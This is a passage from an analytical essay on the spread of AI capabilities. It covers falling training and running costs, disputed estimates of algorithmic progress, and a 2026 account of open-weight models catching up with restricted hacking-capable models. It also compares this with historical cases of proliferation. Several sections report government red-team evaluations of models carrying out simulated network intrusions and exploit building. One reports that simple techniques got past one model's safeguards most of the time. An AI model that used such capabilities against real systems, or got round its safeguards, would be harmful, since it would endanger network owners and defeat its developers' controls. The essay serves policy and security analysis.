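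Past AI capabilities have become cheaper to train. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training software to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The final training run for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that.

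### A formula for the fall

Two trends bring the cost down. Hardware improves, so a dollar buys more calculation. Algorithmic efficiency improves too, so reaching a given level of performance takes less calculation. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency also include the effect of better training data. If hardware improves by a factor of *h* each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of *a*, then:

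cost after *t* years = first cost ÷ (*h* × *a*)^*t*

Suppose a capability first costs $100 million and the two trends together cut the cost threefold a year. It costs about $33 million after one year, $11 million after two and $3.7 million after three, and it reaches $1 million after about 4.2 years. At a tenfold yearly fall it gets there in two. The general solution is:

*t* = log(first cost ÷ target cost) ÷ log(*h* × *a*)

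A higher starting price delays the fall to $1 million, but not by much. If the capability first costs $1 billion instead of $100 million, the fall takes 2.1 years longer when costs drop threefold a year and one year longer when they drop tenfold a year.

Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which makes *h* about 1.4. With no algorithmic progress, the cost would take about 13 years to fall from $100 million to $1 million. The actual time depends mostly on *a*, which is much harder to measure.

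The formula covers only the compute for one successful training run. A real project also has to pay for data, failed attempts and staff who know the better methods. The formula also treats *h* and *a* as constants, although both vary.

### GPT-2, from $43,000 to $48

GPT-2 has an unusually well-documented price history because the programmer Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, keeps trying to reproduce it more cheaply. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), he puts the original cost at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 units running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. He took these details from a 2019 Reddit thread and a Hugging Face page, so the figure is a reconstruction, not OpenAI's own accounting. It is plausible, since the Brown students who trained OpenGPT-2 in August 2019 valued their computing at about $50,000.

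| Date | Hardware | Training time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 TPU v3 units | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | 8 H100 chips | 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | 8 H100 chips | 12 hours | $290 |
| January 2026 | 8 H100 chips | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | 8 H100 chips | 2.02 hours | $48 |

The 2024 figure comes from *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (Best of AI, 2024), a summary of Karpathy's post about an earlier project, and the 2025 figure comes from *nanochat* (Willison, 2025). For the 2026 runs, Karpathy required a model to beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that the cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The March record brings the total drop to about 900-fold. Karpathy's project page, *nanochat*, says the run could cost as little as $15 on a spot instance, which is spare capacity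 that a cloud company rents out cheaply and can take back at short notice.

The training runs in the last four rows all used the same kind of machine, whose rental price fell only from $28 to $24 an hour. Nearly all of the 14-fold fall in cost since July 2024 therefore came from shorter training runs. Karpathy attributes the speedup to faster software, a better procedure for adjusting the weights, changes to the network's design and better training text. Switching to a different public dataset in March cut training time by more than a quarter.

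Some of that improvement was easy to find. Karpathy had not tested his 2024 version thoroughly and had said it was not well tuned. But a contest to speed up training of the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, has also produced rapid gains. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, counts 77 records by 36 people between May 2024 and March 2026. These records reduced the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. METR warns that training a model with more than 100 billion weights is probably very different.

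The $48 excludes the many earlier experiments, including the failed ones. But Karpathy published the code, so the next person can skip those experiments and pay only for the final run. Many of his best ideas came from the contest, whose participants had published their work and so, like the volunteers who scanned the PGP book, saved everyone else from repeating the slow part.

A $48 copy of GPT-2 is no cause for worry; Karpathy compares using it to talking to a kindergartener. But if costs keep falling at the same rate, a capability that costs $100 million would cost $1 million five years later.

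### Newcomers and leaders

Cheaper training helps large developers as well as small ones. Pilz and colleagues express a model's performance *p* as a function of the money invested, *i*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The function *f*ₕ converts dollars into computation, and *f*ₐ converts computation into performance. When either function improves, a given level of performance costs less (the access effect), and a given amount of money buys more performance (the performance effect).

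Suppose one developer can spend $100 million on a model and another only $1 million, and that costs fall fourfold a year. After about 3.3 years, the smaller developer can match what the larger one can do today. But by then the larger developer can spend its $100 million on a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. The smaller one is still 3.3 years behind, and it stays there as long as their budgets and the rate of decline don't change. In practice, the gap widens because the biggest spenders have increased their budgets faster than everyone else and keep some of their improvements to themselves.

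The gap between richer and poorer developers closes when extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly do better than a poorer one. But a tiny advantage may be worth a great deal in markets where one firm's model competes directly with another's. Pilz and colleagues give trading and law as examples.

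For dangerous capabilities, the access effect matters more. Suppose a model needs a certain level of performance to help a novice grow a virus. More developers can reach that level every year, and a leader's better model doesn't reduce their number. The leader may be able to use its better model for defense, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues think this could fail in biology, where attackers may have a large advantage. They also warn that a capability can appear abruptly while measured performance rises smoothly, so a developer may not know what level is dangerous until its model reaches it.

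All this assumes that each newcomer has to train its own model, which is unnecessary once a leader publishes its weights.

### The dispute over algorithmic progress

In 2024 Anson Ho of Epoch AI and several coauthors estimated, from data on hundreds of language models, that algorithmic efficiency improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or roughly threefold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the improvements behind that estimate and had trouble finding them.

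They trained small models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects. They then added estimates from other research for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data and designs that use only part of the network for each piece of text. That brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

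Their explanation is that some improvements save more compute in larger models. The most important was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. A transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a better level. The other was a change in how developers divide their compute between a bigger network and more training text. The earlier rule, Kaplan scaling, used too little text. Chinchilla scaling, which replaced it in 2022, saves more compute as models grow.

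Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to the compute of leading models in 2023 and attribute a 352-fold gain to the transformer, a 3.7-fold gain to the new scaling rule, and a 2.6-fold gain to the remaining improvements. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and the scaling rule, provide 88% of it, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The 2024 estimate is still 6.5 times larger, and the difference might be due to better data, among other things.

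The 3,360 figure is an extrapolation from very small experiments. The largest transformer had 29 million weights, less than a quarter as many as the smallest GPT-2, and the largest LSTM had about 20 million. The researchers extrapolate to more than 10,000 times the compute that any of these models used. Over that range, a small error in the slope produces a large error in the estimate, and they acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The result for small models is much more reliable because they measured most of it directly.

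If the study's findings about scale are correct, small developers have gained much less from new algorithms than large developers have. At the smallest scales in the study, algorithmic progress over a decade might have been only 20-fold, compared with 32-fold from hardware. Limits on compute would then also slow algorithmic progress, because developers could neither fully use the improvements that depend on scale nor easily discover them.

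Projecting the old rate forward is also risky, because developers have already adopted the transformer and Chinchilla scaling and can't gain from adopting them again. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever-larger modern models would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency over LSTMs even if nobody invented anything new, because the transformer's advantage grows with size. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same models would show a constant twofold advantage. The comparison with a transformer is the relevant one for estimating how quickly a 2026 model will become cheap to match.

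### Newer estimates

Other recent estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to put all the models on one scale, even those that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that:

capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

where *k* is how much capability rises with compute and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods and data. To find *k*, they looked at families of Meta's Llama models, whose members differ in size but share a training method. It averaged 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

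*e*^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The answer is sensitive to *k*. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a fourfold fall, and using only Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold fall. The full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues also assumed that improvements are worth the same at every scale, because they did not have enough data to test this. Gundlach and colleagues dispute that assumption.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho criticizes his own 2024 estimate, which assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting this could make the estimated progress up to nine times slower. Even so, his best guess is now a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Unlike the 2024 estimate, the new estimate includes the later stages of training, where reasoning models made large gains.

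Ho finds his own estimate of tenfold a year hard to explain. At that rate, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, yet their designs are not that different. He suspects that much of the improvement comes from better data, including text written by other models. Some of that gain comes from how compute is counted, because the total for a new model normally leaves out the compute used to train the model that wrote the text.

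To test the role of data directly, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of the two. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they improved efficiency about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, well short of the 44-fold gain that multiplying the separate gains would give.

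These were tiny models, and Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large ones, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Nearly all the datasets also came from the same web scrape, so this source of progress may run out. While it lasts, though, it helps capabilities spread, because anyone can download a better public dataset and use it to train models more cheaply.

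The table uses the formula to show what each estimate would mean for a $100 million capability, assuming that hardware also improves 1.4-fold a year.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Years until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57-fold | 5.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2023 models | 2.1-fold | 4.2 |
| Ho and coauthors, 2024 | 3-fold | 3.2 |
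| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2.2 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 1.7 |

The rows don't measure quite the same thing, and the first comes from models far smaller than any that cost $100 million. Still, the estimates imply that a capability stays expensive for somewhere between two and six years. It would stay out of smaller developers' reach for a decade only at the very bottom of the published ranges, where algorithmic progress nearly stops.

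### Running a model

Training is a one-time cost, but users pay every time they run a model, and that price has fallen even faster. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across six tests, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, although the fastest declines were recent and might not last. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from MIT, estimates a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year for leading models.

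Some of this fall comes from companies cutting prices to compete, rather than from better technology. *The Price of Progress* tried to remove that effect by looking only at open models, which many companies can host. After also allowing for cheaper hardware, it attributed about a threefold yearly fall to algorithms, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. That is close to the 2024 estimate for training.

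Some users don't need a hosting company, because a capability that at first runs only in a large data center can run on a home computer about a year later. In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. The real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for the tests used to compare them.

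Reasoning models raise costs because their long chains of thought use far more compute on each task. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. But it also made them much more expensive to run, so developers in effect moved part of the cost from training to use.

Prices show the same split. Du (2026) found that the price companies charged per token fell about 600-fold overall from 2020 to 2026. The price of the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years, while prices for the most advanced models showed almost no trend. Reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others. Du's rates are slower than Epoch AI's because Du tracked classes of models, whose quality rose as their prices fell, whereas Epoch AI held quality fixed.

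A high running cost can therefore keep a capability partly scarce even after the weights are public. Each of the Firefox attacks that Ament and colleagues produced with GLM 5.3 took about $1,000 in computing, though the model itself was free. That would discourage a casual attacker but not a ransomware gang. If the price falls as quickly as *The Price of Progress* found for other tasks, an equivalent attack would cost $100 to $200 a year later and $10 to $40 the year after that.

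Running costs also restrict frequent use more than occasional use. In a discussion of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, one commenter accepts that the tasks models do today cost so little that the expense would hardly matter if any of them were catastrophic. An attacker who needs to succeed only once can afford to pay much more per answer than a company that wants to answer millions of questions a day.

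## How a restricted hacking capability became downloadable in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced an AI model that it considered too good at hacking for general release. About seven months later, anyone could download a Chinese model that attacked simulated company networks roughly as well as the successor to Anthropic's model.

### Project Glasswing

The restricted model was Claude Mythos Preview. To break into a computer, an attacker has to find a flaw in its software and then build an exploit, a working method for using that flaw. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. In a post for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself.

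On 7 April, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations that defend important software access to the model, with up to $100 million in free use. The company expected other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and wanted defenders to find and repair as many flaws as possible before then.

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure exploit building, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the lead could be anywhere from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April, was about three months ahead.

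At first the two models had looked almost equal. In an AISI exercise called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show which was better, since two models that each had a 25% chance of success per attempt would get different totals about 80% of the time. AISI had also tested an early version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second exercise that no model had solved before in 3 of 10.

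Even so, OpenAI caught up much sooner than Anthropic had expected. On 23 June, 11 weeks after Glasswing began, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's specialized GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating Anthropic's newest Mythos model on key benchmarks. But both companies kept their weights private.

### The June order

Anthropic had released that newer model, Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Epoch AI, it was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. In one set of simulated attacks, it completed 36.7% of its runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview.

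Later that month, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). The order led the company to switch models off for everyone until 1 July. The White House put another Anthropic model, Fable 5, in the same class, and an official said that any model at that level would have to go through the administration.

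Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had read the research and thought the government's response was disproportionate. The researchers had found flaws by asking the model the kinds of questions defenders ask, which it was meant to answer. It is hard to write a rule that stops attackers from asking the same questions.

The order presumably cut off some defenders too, and it did not affect models that other developers had published. On 16 June, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

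### How far behind open models are

Several groups have tried to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For its July estimate, AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer attacks such as The Last Ones, it got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. From these comparisons, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, shorter than it had measured for the open models of 2025.

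AISI gives less weight to the longer attacks because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall in a long attack because it loses track of its plan, even if it has the hacking skill to continue. On tasks that both models solved every time, the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and the closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, a model from February. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the general lag about six months.

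The four-month lag that Epoch AI reported in May comes from an index of general capability that combines many tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked at hacking alone, and found a lag of 6 to 7 months by comparing GLM 5.3, the next Z.ai model, with earlier closed models. Other evaluators have found lags of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen.

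| Estimate | Subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability | 6 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Other evaluators | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

Epoch AI's two figures suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, but CAISI's suggest the opposite. The subject being tested therefore can't be the only reason the estimates differ, and the choice of tests probably matters too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that it is a mistake to measure every generation of models with the same benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models of a particular era. Once a test becomes too easy for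 the leading models, they all score close to the maximum, and a weaker model can appear to have caught up. Epoch AI thinks this helped make GPT-5.5 look as good as Mythos Preview until harder tests of exploit building came out.

Private benchmarks probably give longer lags because developers can't tune their models for them. But AISI also builds its own tests and gets a shorter lag, so this isn't the full explanation.

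Estimates also differ because there is more than one way to turn scores into months. The four-month lag that Epoch AI found in May corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag also depends on when it is measured. AISI compares release dates, so its figure gives an open model's lag on the day it comes out. If nobody publishes a better open model in the next two months, a four-month lag grows to six.

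These averages are also a poor guide to when open models would be able to build exploits as Mythos Preview did, which the defenders in Glasswing most needed to know. In July, open models still looked some way from being able to do so.

### Kimi K3's weak result

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, the British and American AI institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The most capable American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

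On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but far behind the best American models at 28.5. But in one of its 10 attempts, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack. At a 10% success rate, an attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts, as long as the failures don't alert anyone.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do. The public could not do this, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits. The gap between the models in what a criminal could use was therefore smaller than the gap in their scores.

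According to The Decoder, the result was weak because Moonshot could not distill answers that Anthropic's safeguards had blocked. If that is right, the safeguards briefly delayed the spread of the ability to build exploits.

### GLM 5.3

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM 5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because it considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Anthropic had also given selected partners access first with Glasswing, but Z.ai's partners would have a head start of two weeks.

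Z.ai also objected to Glasswing itself. According to Baptista and Chen, the company argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. The complaint is reasonable because small teams maintain a good deal of the software that everyone else depends on.

The model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, describes its hacking ability as "emergent" and as developing faster than Z.ai expected. The ability can't have been a complete surprise, because Axios reports that the company had trained the model on hacking exercises. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. All the improvement came from post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, which more than doubled its scores on exploit tests. In principle, another well-equipped developer could have made a similar improvement to a copy of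 GLM-5.2 downloaded in June.

Fasano and colleagues conclude that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in the open. In simulated tests, they used simple techniques to get around GLM 5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and other evidence suggests that GLM 5.3 was not yet as good as Mythos Preview. Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months, counted back from August, puts GLM 5.3 level with closed models from January or February. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular saw GLM 5.3 complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open model but still behind the leading models. GLM 5.3 did build exploits against Firefox from start to finish,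 but it may still have succeeded less often than Mythos Preview.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot then announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more compute spent on post-training. After saying that it had reduced the model's hacking ability, Moonshot published the weights in November.

On 8 December AISI published a comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) calls the Kimi model the first open-weight model to reach this level. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the networks in detail.

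| Network | Situation | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | The model starts inside a small company network with antivirus software and other standard protections | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | It starts outside, with no password, and can reach one vulnerable website | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Security reviewers know of no way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

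As in April, results of 3 of 10 and 2 of 10 are too close to rank the models. They also got about equally far in Doing Life, where Kimi reached step 20 of 23 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19.

Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42, according to Martin, but that figure seems to leave out failed attempts. If a failure costs as much as a success, an attacker would spend about $140 per success on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version, which is still very little for a ransomware gang.

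Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it or trick it into helping. If Moonshot did reduce the model's hacking ability, much of it remained. The reduction may have affected exploit building more than network attacks, but AISI did not test exploit building this time. It is also possible that attacking a network depends heavily on a general ability to carry out long tasks on a computer, which Moonshot had been trying to improve.

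The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. Nobody was defending them, the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had built a route through both versions of Doing Life. Martin quotes AISI's warning that success in either version does not necessarily show that a model could get into a "well-defended network". The results are more worrying for the many small organizations that have antivirus software but nobody watching for intruders.

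Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro about four and a half months after Mythos 5 came out, so the lag had hardly changed. AISI points out that open models had still become better at hacking, because the closed models they were following had improved so much in the spring. The best closed models had also kept improving. A week earlier, AISI had reported that two new OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, could break into Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks open-weight models will probably match today's best closed ones in 2027.

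### What defenders did with the interval

The organizations in Glasswing had almost five months before the weights of GLM 5.3 came out, and about seven before those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. They found more than 10,000 flaws in that time, according to Fasano and colleagues. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations and found that the count was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said models like Mythos Preview had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

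Some of this increase was probably due to money, since $100 million pays for a lot of searching and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. For other software, its main advantage may have been that it could test a suspected flaw by building an exploit, which left people fewer false alarms to investigate.

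Repairs went more slowly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by the security company VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to software maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. The real rate may be higher if some maintainers fixed flaws before anyone updated the list, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that repairs were slow.

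Large companies did better. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any full year before 2026, and that the company credits language models for the volume. Customers still have to install those fixes, and the Firefox experiment by Ament and colleagues shows that a published fix can help attackers in the meantime.

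Glasswing also concentrated on software flaws, but a company's safety depends partly on how it runs its network, including what each account is allowed to do, and outsiders can't easily fix that. Zero Energy gives some reason for optimism, because a carefully run network kept out both the best closed model of June and the best open model of November. But it did not keep out GPT-6 Astra, so good administration may protect a network only until open models match Astra.

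The interval therefore mainly helped organizations that had access to Mythos and enough staff to act on what it found, though nobody can say how many attacks the interval prevented.

### Weaknesses in encryption

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

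The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027. According to The Record (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was real and concerned algorithms now in use. The *Financial Times*, as relayed by Bloomingbit (2026), reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common version of RSA in which the product of the two primes is 617 digits long.

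People who want to attack these algorithms now know from the announcement that somebody has succeeded. They also know that AI models found the weaknesses and that two companies did it separately, so success probably didn't depend on one lucky idea. The reassurances also help attackers a little, by letting them ignore the post-quantum standards and, if the *Financial Times* is right, RSA-2048.

It would have been hard to reveal much less, because a huge number of organizations have to replace their encryption and few would hurry without being told why. They also need to know which replacement is safe.

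Nobody can reliably predict when outsiders will rediscover the method. The lags measured for hacking may not apply to mathematics, and the models that found the weaknesses were ahead of any public model. But outsiders matched GCHQ's secret encryption method in less than four years without knowing that it was possible. Today's researchers have the advantage of knowing that this method exists, and their models are improving quickly. Rediscovery could easily come before everyone has switched, given how long websites kept accepting the weak keys of the 1990s.

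Martin reports that on 8 December Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption, following reports that the National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to curb such research. The block will slow down people who depend on Claude, including those who test encryption to improve it, but it won't affect anyone who runs an open-weight model.

New encryption also can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored. If the weaknesses affect the algorithms that encrypted those messages, anyone who stored them may be able to read them after learning the method.

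## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares seven cases by what it takes to copy a capability, whether anyone tried to take it back and what happened.

| Case | What was released | Cost of copying | Tacit skill needed | Bottleneck input | Recall attempted | Defense available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Proof that it works, an official history, stolen designs | Low for documents, very high for a bomb | High | Fissile material | Yes, mostly of material and equipment | Little beyond deterrence | Nine states in 81 years |
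| Lost nuclear skills | Nothing; the skills stayed inside weapons programs | Years of training | Very high | Special materials and plants | No; neglect or dismantlement | Not applicable | Partial loss, slow recovery where tried |
| Rebuilt viruses | Genomes and laboratory methods | Almost nothing for a genome, about $100,000 for horsepox | High, though experts disagree | Synthetic DNA | Yes, of smallpox samples but not of genomes | Vaccines for some viruses | Three viruses rebuilt |
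| Encryption | Papers and software | Almost nothing | Low for users | None | No; export controls | Little, and few people want one | Worldwide use |
| EternalBlue | A working attack program | Almost nothing | Fairly low | Unpatched computers | No | A free patch | Tool survives, with fewer targets |
| Published weights | A model file | Almost nothing | Low for users | Chips, for the largest models | Yes, of LLaMA and WizardLM-2 | Depends on the use | Copies survive |
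| Reproduced models | Results, papers, sometimes outputs | Thousands to millions of dollars, and falling | High for a large model | Compute | No; developers withheld weights | Depends on the use | Rivals caught up in 4 to 7 months |

Encryption, EternalBlue and published model weights were the hardest to contain. Copying them costs almost nothing, and a copy works for someone who could not have made the original.

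Recalls have gone better when the target was a physical object. Libya handed over its centrifuges, and laboratories gave up nearly all their smallpox samples, but neither Meta nor Microsoft could get a file back. Officials only tried to prevent further copies of encryption software, so its spread is evidence about containment rather than recall.

A bottleneck input slows the spread of a technology only while that input stays scarce. Fissile material has stayed scarce for eighty years, while compute keeps getting cheaper. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the remaining bottleneck is the hardware needed to run it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that restricting this hardware would be substantially harder than restricting training, and that verifying the deletion of every copy of a dangerous model would be prohibitively difficult.

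Tacit skill was the only ingredient that disappeared without anyone trying to remove it, and its loss took years of neglect. A defense doesn't make a release more reversible, but it can greatly reduce the harm, as the EternalBlue patch did for computers that had it installed.

### Remembering the technologies that spread

All of these capabilities came into existence, and most spread. A list chosen this way would make technology look unstoppable even if people often refused it. Suppose people considered 100 dangerous technologies, adopted 60 and refused 40. If historians remember nine in ten of the adopted ones but only one in ten of the refused, their record will contain 54 adoptions and four refusals, and the adoption rate will look like 93% instead of 60%.

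The legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes this bias in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) and collects forgotten cases to correct for it. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. Maas thinks his list is probably too short, because some governments must have dropped projects without leaving a public record.

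The list also mixes technologies that were only delayed with projects that may have been bad ideas. Electric cars were as popular as gasoline cars in the United States in the 1900s, then declined, partly because buyers thought gasoline cars more masculine. Rival approaches may have delayed early work on neural networks by decades. Both technologies are now widely used. Nuclear-powered aircraft, by contrast, may never have been worth building. Maas accepts that motives are hard to separate, but warns against assuming that every project a government abandoned was unworkable.

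Most of his cases also ended before anyone had released a working capability, so they show that people can decline to build something, not that they can take it back. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing proliferation, because by the time a technology is spreading, the designs and skills exist and everyone can see the benefits.

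### Resisted temptations

Katja Grace, cofounder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume, and writes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Many of the unpursued technologies would be useless, but she lists some that she guesses would be valuable and that have been slowed by concerns about safety or ethics. For instance, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year.

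Sometimes a useful technology was delayed even though hardly anyone was trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

AI Impacts has looked for stricter examples. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. This excludes useless technologies and those that would have hurt their owners. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated:

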